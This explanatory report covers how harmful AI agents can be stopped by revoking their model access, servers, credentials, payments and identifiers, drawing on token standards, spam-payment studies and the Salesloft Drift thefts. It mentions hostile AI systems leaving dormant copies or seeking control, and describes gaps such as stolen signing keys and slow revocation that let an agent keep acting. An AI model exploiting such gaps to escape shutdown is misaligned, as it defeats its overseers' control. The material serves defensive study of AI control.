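# Cutting off money, credentials and identity to stop harmful AI agents

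## What an AI agent depends on, and who can cut it off

An AI agent is an AI model running in software that lets it take actions, such as calling online services, running code or making payments, without a person approving each step. Organisations already use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for its accounts.

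Accounts matter because an agent has almost nothing of its own. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that an agent has no legal personhood. Whatever standing it has comes from a person or organisation behind it. The model usually runs on a developer's computers and the software around it on a rented server, while its messages and payments go through accounts that somebody opened with a mail company or a bank. Each of those companies can close the account. Withdrawing what a harmful agent needs to act is therefore a way to try to stop it, besides repairing the model.

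A chokepoint is a service that an agent needs and that only a few parties supply and can withhold. Email hardly counts, because hundreds of companies offer free accounts, but a leading AI model may be available only from its developer and a few resellers.

### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) argues that a model alone is not an agent, because it has no memory from one call to the next and no means of acting. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, supplies both. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that the harness runs: the model plans a step, and the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model as input for the next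 plan.

The program that runs the model, called a harness, affects how well the agent performs. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The program also enforces the operator's own limits on the agent. For example, a research agent's program might let it search and read freely but require the user's approval before it signs in, uploads anything or submits a form.

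Anyone trying to stop an agent needs to know that the program holds the credentials, not the model. A model told to send an email only produces a request, which the program executes using its key to the mail account. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on halting AI systems, concludes that because the program is conventional software, revoking a credential, closing an account or severing a connection will stop it whatever the model produces. The main attraction of this approach is that it does not depend on the model's cooperation, although it does depend on the program having no second credential to fall back on.

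The remaining two parts are the host machine and the tools. The host machine is the computer that runs the program, such as a laptop or a rented cloud server. The model usually runs on a different machine. The tools are the functions and outside services that the program can call, such as web search, a mailbox or a database. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) observes that, to the service it calls, an agent is simply a client application. The controls a company already has over other people's software therefore apply to agents too.

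### One agent at work

Suppose a wedding photographer rents an agent to handle print orders. Every Monday it collects the pictures her clients have marked as favourites, orders and pays for the prints, and writes to each client with a delivery date.

The program starts on a server she rents from a cloud company. It sends her instructions to the model developer's servers and gets back a first step, and the developer bills her account. It opens the albums in her account at a photo-sharing service, uploads the chosen files to her account at a print lab, and pays with her business card. Then it emails the clients from an address at her own web domain. It also uses a number she rents from a phone company to text anyone who has asked for a text message.

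That makes eight accounts for a small weekly chore: server, model, albums, lab, card, mailbox, domain and phone number. They fall into five kinds.

| Dependency | In the photographer's case | Who holds the switch | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Account with the model developer | The developer, or a company that resells the model | Get any new plan or decision from that model |
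| Computing | Rented server | The cloud company, or the photographer | Run its program on that machine |
| Logins to other services | Albums, print lab | The service, or the photographer; in a larger firm, the administrator of its logins | Read the albums or place orders |
| Money | Business card | The bank or card issuer | Pay, or keep using anything that charges |
| Names | Email address, phone number, domain, any agent identifier | Mail provider, phone company, domain registrar, issuer of the identifier | Send and receive under that name, or pass checks that require it |

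*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), which is concerned with catastrophes, instead lists physical dependencies: datacentres, networks, robots, factories and power. Whole regions share some of these, so cutting them off can disrupt far more people than closing an account would.

### What each switch leaves running

**Model access.** A provider facing an incident can revoke access to its API (the channel through which programs use a model), isolate the servers that answer requests, or restrict what agents may do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, gives those options to the provider and leaves the organisation that deployed the agent to disable compromised connections and affected applications. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider records every call to the model, with the time and the account, but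 cannot see the agent's tools or outside actions. In that case, the photographer's provider would know that her agent had drafted an email, but not whether the email was sent. The agent's program also keeps running after the provider cuts off the model, and may still carry out instructions it has already received.

**Computing.** Shutting down the server stops the program but leaves the model available to everyone else who calls it, and the operator can start the program again on another machine. The cloud company also has to know which machine to shut down. If the program runs on somebody's home computer, there is no cloud company to ask, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates an AI system that has spread widely across personal computers as much harder to shut down.

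**Logins.** Several parties can cut off the same login. The photographer can withdraw the agent's access to her albums, and so can the photo-sharing service. Larger firms often route logins through an identity provider, a company that verifies identities for many services. One such provider, Okta, offers a "kill switch" for agents, but an administrator has to carry it out manually, and suspicious behaviour does not trigger it. The administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that issues its permissions, and the agent then gets no new permissions. Cutting off one login leaves the others working, so an agent that has lost one tool may retry or send the task through another.

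**Money.** Whoever grants an AI agent access to payments can also take it away. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, proposes governing agents through this access but leaves open who should be in charge. A central bank might handle cases that threaten financial stability while a consumer regulator registers agents' wallets, or a new authority might handle both. The post also acknowledges that an agent could bypass the usual financial chokepoints by holding a crypto wallet and paying under a pseudonym.

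**Names.** An agent often needs an address or a phone number to get the other things it depends on. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent trying to make phone calls. It must find a calling service, which requires a user account and, if the service charges, an authenticated payment. Both can be traced to a person. Agent identifiers, a newer kind of name, are records that show a service which agent is making a request. The effect of blocking an identifier depends on what it refers to. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the agent as somebody has configured it, the single running process, and the authority that a person has delegated. Thousands of customers may share the photographer's model, so blocking the model would affect all of them, whereas blocking one process would end only this Monday's run.

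### Keys and tokens

A credential is any secret or signed statement that a service accepts as proof of who is asking or what they may do. The photographer's agent has several.

To connect it to the model, she copies an API key, a long string of characters, from the developer's website into the program's settings, and the program sends the key with every request. An API key is a long-lived secret that gives software access to a service. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that anyone who has the key can use it. The service cannot tell her agent from a thief who has copied the key, or tell apart two programs that share it. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 45.6% of organisations running agents on shared API keys. Withdrawing a shared key stops every program that relies on it, including the harmless ones.

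Access to the photo albums works differently. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) sets out a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account, and illustrates it with a printing service that needs somebody's photos. If the agent takes the printing service's place, it sends the photographer to a login page that the photo service trusts. She signs in there, so her password never reaches the agent, and approves a limited request, such as reading two albums. An authorization server, the machine that issues permissions, then gives the agent an access token, which is a usually short-lived credential that lets its holder do specified things. The agent presents the token with each request, and the server that stores the photos checks it before releasing anything.

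By the next Monday that access token has expired. The authorization server may therefore have also issued a refresh token, which lasts longer and is used only to obtain new access tokens. The program sends it to the authorization server, never to the server with the photos, and the photographer notices nothing. If she has withdrawn the agent's access in the meantime, the refresh fails and the program has to ask for her approval again, as the developer guide *Refresh Tokens* explains.

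Some tokens are only reference numbers, which the photo server looks up to check that they are genuine. Others contain the details of the permission and a digital signature, which the issuer makes with a signing key. A thief with the photographer's access token can read two albums until it expires, but a thief with the signing key can make tokens for any customer of the service. Retiring the key is also drastic, because every token that depends on it fails once the servers stop accepting the key. If a server checks only a token's signature and expiry date, it will keep accepting a revoked token until the token expires.

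### Freeze, seizure, revocation and suspension

People use these words loosely, but they name different acts, and a mistake is easier to put right after some than after others.

A freeze blocks the movement of money or assets without changing who owns them. If the bank freezes the photographer's account, she still owns the balance, but the agent's card payments fail. Freezes are designed to be reversible, and one made under a legal order lasts as long as the order does.

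Seizure takes control of an asset, domain or server away from its holder, normally under a court order. An authority that seizes a domain decides where its web traffic and email go. A court can order the domain's return, but that takes another legal step, and in the meantime clients' messages don't reach the holder.

Revocation permanently invalidates a credential before it expires. The issuer can still restore the agent's access by issuing a new credential, so correcting a mistaken revocation means logging in again or installing a new key everywhere the old one was used.

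Suspension temporarily disables an account or agent identity but keeps its record. Surapani and colleagues recommend four states for an agent's identity (registered, active, suspended and retired), partly so that nobody confuses withdrawing access with deleting the history that an investigator will want. *Bitstring Status List v1.0*, a technical standard by Longley, Sporny and Steele, lists suspension and revocation as separate examples of the status that an issuer can publish for a signed digital credential.

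Industry usage is less strict. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a paper on company security, describes "containments" that revoke some or all of a user's or agent's access. Some end when the user passes a challenge, and others end only when the security team lifts them, perhaps after interviewing the user and a manager. Most of these are suspensions in the sense above, because the access can be restored.

### Three kinds of case

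How much any of this can achieve depends on who is behind the accounts.

The simplest case is a rented agent with an identifiable customer, like the photographer's. She gave the model developer her real name and a working card, and all eight accounts can be traced to her. If the agent misbehaves, the companies involved can cut it off. They can also call her, which may be quicker. Chocron and colleagues regard a model on a provider's servers as the default for capable agents, because the operator doesn't have to pay to run a model and gets immediate access to the strongest ones.

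Malicious operators like those models for the same reasons, and some run their agents on stolen or fraudulent accounts. Every switch in the table still works on such an account. But the name on the account is false or belongs to a victim, so a telephone call reaches the wrong person or nobody, and a freeze may affect someone whose card details were stolen. The operator may also have spare accounts.

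Some operators run an agent on their own copy of a model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. When an operator does this, no model provider logs the agent's calls or can refuse them. Many people, however, use published models through hosting companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI, where Chocron and colleagues note that the calls still pass through an account. If the operator also owns the hardware, no computing provider can cut the agent off either, so others can only target its logins, money and names. The agent needs those only to the extent that its task involves other people's systems, and the operator may have stolen them.

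## When cutting off a resource stops an agent

Closing the photographer's accounts would end her agent's work quickly. Closing a bank account might make no difference to an agent that runs on its operator's own hardware and uses stolen passwords. The general argument for acting on chokepoints has five premises:

1. The agent needs the resource to do the harm.
2. Few parties supply the resource, and somebody can compel them to withhold it.
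3. Those parties can pick out the agent's accounts.
4. The cut takes effect before the agent has done most of the harm.
5. The agent cannot soon replace what it has lost.

If all five are true, withholding the resource stops the harm. What happens otherwise depends on which one is false.

Cutting off a resource does not stop an agent that doesn't need it. For example, an agent can still delete somebody's files after its bank account is frozen. If the agent does need the resource but many companies supply it, or the suppliers are beyond the reach of any court or regulator, the operator can get it elsewhere. If a supplier cannot tell the agent's accounts from other people's, as with a shared API key, it must either leave the agent alone or cut off innocent customers too.

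Cutting off a resource too late may preserve evidence and prevent further harm, but it doesn't undo most of the damage. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015), a survey of research on internet crime, reports that luxury brands typically needed two months to seize the web domains of shops selling counterfeits, which gave the shops plenty of time to sell. Late freezes of stablecoins (crypto-tokens meant to hold the value of a currency) also catch less money. If the operator can easily replace the resource, even a fast and accurate cutoff only interrupts the agent. Twitter once disabled several million fake accounts before dealers could sell them to spammers, but it did nothing to prevent new registrations, and the dealers were selling again within two weeks.

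### Stopping, slowing, containing and deterring

An agent has stopped when its harmful activity ends and does not resume. If the agent continues at a lower rate, or keeps coming back on new accounts, cutting off the resource has only slowed it.

Containing an agent limits what it can reach, but the agent may still be running somewhere. A company might block an agent's logins without finding the server it runs on. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment from neutralisation, which removes the threat itself, and warns that relaxing containment before neutralising the threat brings back the original danger. The threat could remain if, for example, a hostile AI system has left dormant copies on other devices.

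Deterrence works earlier, when an operator who expects to lose the accounts and the money in them decides not to start. Gruetzemacher suggests it could also work on AI systems, because one considering a bid for control would be less certain of success if people had credible means of containing it. That is conjecture about future systems, whereas there is better evidence on human operators, much of it from the spam trade.

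### Response time and harm

Response time is the time from the start of the harmful activity until the cut takes effect. It has four parts. Somebody has to notice the harm (detection), establish which agent and operator are behind the account (attribution) and authorise the cut (decision). The order then has to reach every system that must enforce it (propagation). As a rough approximation:

*harm before the cut = rate of harm × response time*

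Suppose an agent is using stolen card details to buy gift cards through an account at an online shop, causing losses of $100 a minute. The numbers here are invented. Once somebody notices, tracing the account and getting approval to close it takes ten minutes. The shop's servers then take an hour to enforce the closure, because they accept existing logins until those expire. A better system would enforce it in one minute.

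| Time to detect the fraud | Loss if enforcement takes 60 minutes | Loss if enforcement takes 1 minute | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $8,000 | $2,100 | $5,900 (74%) |
| 2 days | $295,000 | $289,100 | $5,900 (2%) |

Faster enforcement saves the shop $5,900 whether it detects the fraud in ten minutes or two days. That is most of the loss if detection takes ten minutes, but only a small part if it takes two days. In the slower case, the shop would do better to work on detection, since noticing the fraud a day earlier would save $144,000.

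Detection and response can both be slow. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured phishing attacks, which use fake websites to collect people's passwords. The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Anti-phishing organisations detected it nine hours after the first visit, and browser warnings took another seven hours to peak, 16 hours into the attack. Instant warnings would still have left the nine-hour delay before detection.

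The decision to cut off a resource can also take time, particularly if nobody has agreed beforehand what justifies it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response.

Leakage and replacement add to the harm after the cut. Leakage is activity that continues despite the cut, for instance through a still-open account at another shop. Replacement happens when the operator gets a substitute for the closed account. Suppose the first shop responds in 21 minutes, a tenth of the fraud continues at another shop, and the operator needs five hours to open a new account at the first. Leakage during those five hours costs $3,000, more than the $2,100 lost before the cut. The agent then resumes at full speed, and the shop has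 to find it again.

If this keeps happening, the result depends on how the shop's response time compares with the operator's replacement time. An operator who needs five hours to replace each account has a working one for 21 minutes out of every 321, or about 7% of the time. If the shop responds just as fast to an operator with spare accounts, who might need only one minute, that operator would have a working account about 95% of the time. Even in the first case, the shop has only slowed the agent, unless the operator runs out of accounts or decides that the fraud no longer pays.

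The approximation assumes that harm accumulates steadily, but often it doesn't. An agent that copies a confidential database does most of its damage at once, and closing its accounts afterwards won't get the data back. Harm can also accelerate. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

### How researchers found the spammers' banks

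Around 2010, much of the world's junk email advertised pills, replica watches and pirated software. The spammers usually worked on commission for businesses called affiliate programmes, which supplied the websites, took the payments and arranged delivery. When a customer paid by card, the money went from their bank, through Visa or Mastercard, to a bank that held a merchant account for the programme.

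In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business with the fewest substitutes. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites with automated browsers and grouped them by the affiliate programme behind them. They found 45 programmes using about 69,000 domains. They then attempted 120 purchases, each with its own prepaid Visa card, and the card issuer told them which bank had handled the payment. The sellers' banks authorised 76 of the purchases and completed 56.

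Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The researchers didn't buy from every site, so to calculate this figure they weighted each programme by the amount of spam advertising it and assumed that all its sites used the same bank. Their purchases supported this assumption, with two small exceptions.

Other parts of the business also looked concentrated. A single Russian company, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a spammer who lost a domain could buy another for under a dollar, and basic hosting that ignored complaints cost as little as $30 a month. A merchant account was much harder to replace. The researchers found nobody who would provide one in less than five days, even among middlemen who specialised in risky businesses. When they repeated their purchases over the next four months, many programmes had changed banks,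 but only one bank was new to the study.

Levchenko and colleagues doubted that pressuring these banks one at a time would work, because a seller could probably find a new bank before the old one gave in. They proposed instead that the American banks that issue customers' cards refuse certain kinds of payment to a list of the sellers' banks. Investigators could update the list with a few test purchases faster than sellers could open new accounts, which would make the response time in the model above shorter than the replacement time.

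### What happened when the accounts closed

The companies whose products the shops were counterfeiting instead used the card networks' own rules. According to Krebs on Security (2012), a security news site, Visa or Mastercard responds to a complaint by warning the merchant's bank, which investigates and may contest the complaint. If the bank does not contest it, it has to prevent further such sales or pay escalating fines.

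*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 selling counterfeit software for over two years. The researchers attempted 676 purchases, of which 429 succeeded, and the payments went through 30 banks. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints against merchant accounts. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

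Losing an account didn't necessarily shut down a programme. The study compares 48 accounts that fell out of use after complaints with 185 that fell out of use without complaints.

| What happened next | Pharmacies, after complaint | Pharmacies, no complaint | Software, after complaint | Software, no complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme used another account at the same bank | 3 | 49 | 2 | 18 |
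| Programme used a different bank | 25 | 66 | 8 | 18 |
| Researchers could no longer buy | 4 (13%) | 26 (18%) | 6 (38%) | 8 (18%) |

Complaints mainly forced pharmacy programmes to change banks. Programmes that lost an account after a complaint were no more likely to stop selling than those that lost one for another reason. Changing banks could still be expensive, because banks commonly held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, and a seller who lost the account could lose that money, which McCoy and colleagues write could exceed $1 million.

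The software sellers did much worse than the pharmacies. Microsoft began its complaints in November 2011, according to slides by Savage (2013), a co-author of both studies. On 20 November one seller announced that its bank had suddenly frozen its accounts. Two days later a programme called OEMPay closed while it looked for another bank. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to Microsoft's persistence. The campaign targeted every software programme and went after each new account, so even a bank willing to take risky customers had little reason to accept these sellers. The complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacy trade was larger and more profitable.

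The comparison has several weaknesses. Only 16 of the software accounts had received complaints. One of the sellers' main banks, Latvijas Krajbanka, was caught up in a Baltic banking crisis the same November, so Microsoft did not cause all of the disruption. Some sellers had also learned to recognise investigators, so a refused order did not always mean that the seller had lost its bank. But the programmes' own closure announcements support the conclusion that the campaign did serious damage.

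Surviving sellers adapted, though usually with some drawback. Some pharmacies asked new customers for a photo of their driving licence, and one spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders were now going through. Others disguised what they sold. Close to 90% of pharmacy payments had the correct category code in 2010, but by 2012 almost half were labelled as cosmetics, groceries or something else, and a bank that found out had grounds to close the account. Two programmes that sold software stopped offering the complaining company's products and kept their banks. McCoy (2016) reported in a conference talk that rogue payment companies were building systems to filter out test purchases and sharing blacklists of suspected investigators.

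In a later case, a business under similar pressure lost about half its monthly revenue but kept taking customers' money. *Booted* (2017), by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, analysed leaked records of vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for paying customers and earned over $597,000 in two years. PYMNTS, a payments news site, quotes the paper's finding that revenue peaked at over $42,000 a month just before PayPal started closing the service's accounts, then fell to just over $20,000 in the last full month on record.

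### Which agents have the same weakness

The spam trade depended on steady small payments from ordinary people, most of whom could pay only by Visa or Mastercard. McCoy and colleagues cite data from one large online pharmacy that received over 95% of its revenue through card networks. Sellers who lost card payments tried PayPal and Bitcoin, by all accounts without success, because their customers wouldn't switch. Some pharmacies sold only to existing customers, but repeat orders made up only about 30% of sales.

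The sellers also had to accept orders from strangers, so anyone could buy something and, with the card issuer's help, find out which bank handled the shop's payments. Identifying the bank therefore cost a few tens of dollars. Because the business existed to make money, losing its income removed the reason to send the spam.

An agent that runs a fraudulent shop or sells subscriptions to a scam has all of these weaknesses. Using AI to write the adverts or answer customers does not change how customers pay. The spam studies are good evidence that persistent action against merchant accounts could hurt such an agent's operator, though the pharmacies' experience suggests occasional complaints would only make the operator change banks.

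Many harmful agents would not need income from customers. An operator can pay for an agent's servers and model access in advance. An agent that steals a large sum once doesn't need a merchant account, so others can intervene only before the money moves out of reach. Someone who wants to sabotage a rival or influence an election may be willing to lose money. Thomas and colleagues note that people already buy criminal services for political and anti-competitive purposes, as well as for profit. In such cases, cutting off payments works only if the agent still needs to buy something.

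Attribution may also be harder. Investigators can make a test purchase from a shop, but an agent that breaks into computers doesn't need to sell anything to anyone, so they have to rely on whatever traces it leaves on the systems it uses.

A rented agent also needs continuing access to its model, and losing that access affects it much sooner than losing revenue would. But the operator may already have a second model account, and closing the first usually costs them far less than the money a bank held back from a pill seller.

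## Revoking API keys and access tokens

If the photographer's agent starts ordering hundreds of prints that nobody asked for, she can revoke its credentials. How soon the orders stop depends on how each service checks credentials.

### What happens when she revokes one

The API key for the model is the simplest credential to revoke. The account holder deletes the key on the developer's website, and the developer's system marks its record of the key as invalid. When the agent's program next sends a request with that key, the server checks the record and returns an error instead of the model's response. If the developer's servers each keep their own copy of the records, the deletion takes effect on each server when its copy updates. Many API keys have no expiry date, so a thief can keep using a leaked key until somebody notices and deletes it.

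For the photo albums, the program holds an access token and perhaps a refresh token. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, set out the standard way to cancel these, which engineers call RFC 7009:

1. The program sends the token to a special address at the authorization server, along with the program's own credentials.
2. The server checks those credentials and confirms that it issued the token to that program.
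3. The server invalidates the token. If it has many machines, some may learn of this later than others.
4. Depending on its policy, the server also invalidates related tokens and the permission behind them.

The OAuth 2.0 token revocation standard (RFC 7009) requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If a server can't revoke access tokens, an agent whose refresh token has been revoked can keep using its current access token until it expires.

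This procedure suits a harmless program whose user has logged out or uninstalled it. It is of little use against a harmful agent, because the agent's own program has to make the request. The photographer would have to withdraw her permission on the photo service's settings page, or the service would have to invalidate the tokens itself. The standard allows both and tells programmers to expect a token to stop working at any time, but leaves the method to each service.

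### Looking up a token, or checking a list

The server that stores the photos also has to check whether the token is still valid. If the token is only a reference number, the server can look it up. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised this lookup as RFC 7662. The photo server sends the token to the authorization server, which replies whether the token is active. For a revoked token, the reply is "false", without a reason.

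Surapani and colleagues argue for checking an agent's permission each time it uses a tool, instead of relying on broad permission granted at the start. Looking up the permission each time adds traffic and a short delay to each request, so many services save the answer and reuse it. Richer warns that a revoked token can keep working until the saved answer expires. Services that handle very sensitive data can stop saving answers, but then every request needs a lookup.

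The photo server can check a signed token without a lookup, which is fast and works even when the authorization server is down. But it will keep accepting a revoked token until the token expires, unless it is notified of the revocation separately. When Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote their standard in 2013, there was no standard way to send that notice.

Websites had already run into this problem. A web certificate is a signed statement that links a site's name to its encryption key, and browsers check the signature themselves. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) reviews the attempts to revoke certificates. Published lists of revoked certificates scaled poorly. Online queries about individual certificates revealed to a third party which sites people were visiting. Websites could instead fetch their certificate's status and pass it to the browser, which dealt with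 some of these problems but made the status less up to date. Another option is to issue short-lived credentials and keep replacing them, which puts more load on the issuer.

Looker and colleagues propose a compromise for tokens. The issuer gives each token a position in a list, where one or more bits show whether the token is valid, invalid or suspended. It signs and compresses the list, which can cover millions of tokens. A service downloads the whole list and checks any token against it, so the issuer doesn't learn which token the service is checking. In November 2026, the specification was in final editing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

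Revocation is still delayed because services keep copies of the list. Suppose an issuer publishes a new list every ten minutes, and services keep each copy for ten minutes after downloading it. If the issuer revokes a token just after publishing a list, the change appears in the next one, ten minutes later. A service that downloaded the old list just before then will rely on it for almost another ten minutes, so the revoked token can work for nearly 20 minutes. The specification also describes a stricter schedule, in which services count the ten minutes from when the issuer made the list, which would reduce the worst case here to slightly over ten minutes.

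### Sending the news to every service

An issuer can also send out notices of revocations as they happen. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending security notices between companies' systems. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines notices about login sessions, including one for a revoked session. The OpenID Foundation (2025), the standards body behind both, approved final versions in September 2025 and listed Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters. A further specification, meant to help different companies' products work together, is unfinished. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), its working group decided in September 2026 to revise it and restart the review.

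Neither standard gives an outside investigator a simple way to order a service to cancel everything at once. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes one. A company's identity provider or security tool would send a single request naming a user, and the authorization server would have to revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and require a new login before issuing more. The server should also invalidate the user's access tokens, but this is optional because it may be impractical for signed tokens. A successful reply means only that revocation has begun. The server can optionally send a second notice when it has finished.

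The request identifies a person rather than an agent, so if the photographer's agent works under her login, cancelling all her tokens would also log her out of her own devices. Parecki warns that attackers could use these requests to lock people out, and recommends strict limits on who can send them for which users. The proposal was one author's draft with no formal standing at the IETF, and it expired in August 2026.

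A company can also receive a notice and fail to act on it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with eight gateways, which are programs that check an agent's requests before passing them to its tools. Two receivers each forwarded revocation notices to four gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every notice, so the sender had no sign of a problem, but its four gateways kept accepting the revoked permission. In each of 30 trials, 112 of 225 calls went through and changed a file or a database. When the connection worked, no calls went through. A repeat on a second set of machines gave the same result.

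The researchers had assigned 112 calls to the disconnected gateways, so the figure doesn't measure how common such faults are. They also tested a live agent, running on GPT-4.1-mini, that could change its plans when a call failed. With revocation working, the agent made 31 further calls over 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. With the fault, it made 344 further calls over 20 runs. All of them went through, making 145 changes to files and databases. Liu and colleagues recommend treating a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and separate records show that no forbidden action followed.

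### How long a revoked token can keep working

If services check signed tokens themselves and receive no lists or notices, the longest that an agent can keep its access is roughly:

*worst-case exposure = refresh delay + token lifetime + caching time*

The refresh delay is the time until every part of the authorization server stops issuing new tokens. In the worst case, the agent gets a new token just before that happens and can use it for its full lifetime. A service may accept the token for even longer if it caches its earlier acceptance and doesn't recheck the expiry date for a while.

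The table uses invented figures: a refresh delay of one minute, a caching time of two minutes and an agent that makes one call a second. To show the drawbacks, it also assumes that 100,000 agents use the same authorization server and that each renews its token only when the token expires. The last column shows how many agents would have lost access by the end of a 30-minute outage of that server, ignoring the caching time.

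| Token lifetime | Worst-case exposure | Calls in that time | Renewals per second, all agents | Agents without access after a 30-minute failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8 minutes | 480 | 333 | All |
| 1 hour | 63 minutes | 3,780 | 28 | Half |
| 1 day | 24 hours 3 minutes | 86,580 | 1 | 2% |

Exposure would usually be shorter, because on average a revocation comes halfway through a token's life. For one-hour tokens, exposure would average 33 minutes.

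Replacing one-day tokens with one-hour tokens looks worthwhile here, because it shortens the worst case by 23 hours and adds 27 renewals a second. Going down to five minutes shortens it by only another 55 minutes, adds about 300 more renewals a second and makes every agent depend on a server that can't be down for more than a few minutes. Programs can renew their tokens early for some protection from failures, but a five-minute token never gives them more than five minutes.

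Even so, five-minute tokens put much less load on the authorization server than looking up the token on every call. The same 100,000 agents would generate 100,000 lookups a second, and if the server failed, they would all stop immediately. A service could accept tokens without checking them during the failure, but then revoked tokens would start working again.

How long a token should last also depends on what it permits. An hour may be acceptable for a token that can only read wedding pictures, but even five minutes is too long for one that can delete them, because 480 calls are more than enough to do the damage. For that token, it would be worth checking before each deletion that it is still valid.

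South suggests limiting the number of times an agent can use a credential, because agents act too quickly for time limits to offer much protection. An agent with a 20-call token can make at most 20 calls, however long revocation takes. But if several services accept the same token, they have to share a running count, which brings back much of the communication that signed tokens were designed to avoid.

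### When a thief has the signing key

All these methods depend on only the issuer being able to make valid tokens, but a thief with the signing key can make them too. Services check each token's signature with the public key that matches the signing key, so the forged tokens pass.

Revoking tokens isn't enough once a thief has stolen the key that the issuer signs them with. The issuer can cancel every token it has issued, but it has no record of the forged ones, and the thief can make more. Short lifetimes don't help either, because the thief chooses the expiry date. If the issuer publishes a status list showing which tokens have been revoked, the thief can give a forged token the list position of somebody else's valid token, so that the forged one also appears valid. Looker and colleagues also allow issuers to sign their status lists with the same key as their tokens, in which case the thief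 could forge the lists too.

Looking up each token helps only if the authorization server keeps a record of the tokens it has issued. Richer describes servers that keep such a record and others that read the details in the token and verify its signature. A server that relied on the signature alone would report a forged token as active if its signature were valid.

The issuer therefore has to replace the key. It creates a new pair, starts signing with the new secret key, publishes the new public key and withdraws the old one. In a routine replacement, services can accept both keys until the old tokens expire, and users notice nothing. After a theft, accepting both would keep the forged tokens working, so the issuer has to withdraw the old key immediately, which also makes every genuine token signed with it fail.

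A service that has saved a copy of the old public key will keep accepting tokens forged with the stolen signing key until it updates the copy. If an engineer entered the public key by hand, somebody has to replace it by hand, and until then the service will also reject genuine tokens signed with the new key.

Customers' programs then need new tokens. A program can get one without the user logging in again if it has a refresh token that the authorization server looks up in its own records. If the refresh tokens were also signed with the stolen key, users will have to log in again. The programs also request new tokens at the same time. A server with only enough capacity for normal renewals would need a full token lifetime, such as five minutes or a day, to replace them all.

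Replacing the signing key also does not remove anything the thief has already set up with forged tokens, such as a new account or API key. The issuer and its customers have to find and remove these separately.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025 several companies had to revoke tokens on a large scale. Salesloft makes Drift, an AI chatbot for sales and marketing teams. Many customers had connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records, so Drift held OAuth tokens for those accounts. The chatbot did not misuse them. CyberScoop reports that an intruder got into Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service for storing code, as early as March, and later took customers' tokens from Drift's cloud systems.

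The thief used the tokens to get into Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. On 20 August Salesforce and Salesloft announced that they had revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce. TechTarget says more than 700 organisations were affected, but Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, said only that over 700 were "potentially impacted", according to Cyber Jill's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

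The first round of revocations missed some compromised tokens. On 28 August, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thief had also compromised tokens for Drift's email product. They advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Google revoked the affected email tokens and stopped Drift from connecting to Google Workspace, its office software, according to *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations*, a notice to clients from the law firm Lowenstein.

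Central revocation let Salesforce and Salesloft cancel all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce without waiting for hundreds of customers to act. But they did so 12 days after the first known theft and two days after the last. Detecting the thief a week earlier could have prevented much of the theft, while revoking the tokens faster once the companies had decided to act would have prevented none of it.

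Revoking Drift's tokens also could not fully contain the damage. Cybersecurity Dive describes the thefts as a campaign to harvest credentials. Any working password or key in the stolen records would remain useful to the thief until its owner changed it, so each customer had to find out what its records contained.

The mass revocation also cut off customers whose data the thief had never touched. After an investigation, Salesforce restored its connection with Salesloft's main platform in September, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that Salesforce kept Drift disabled until further notice.

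## Stopping delegated and half-finished work

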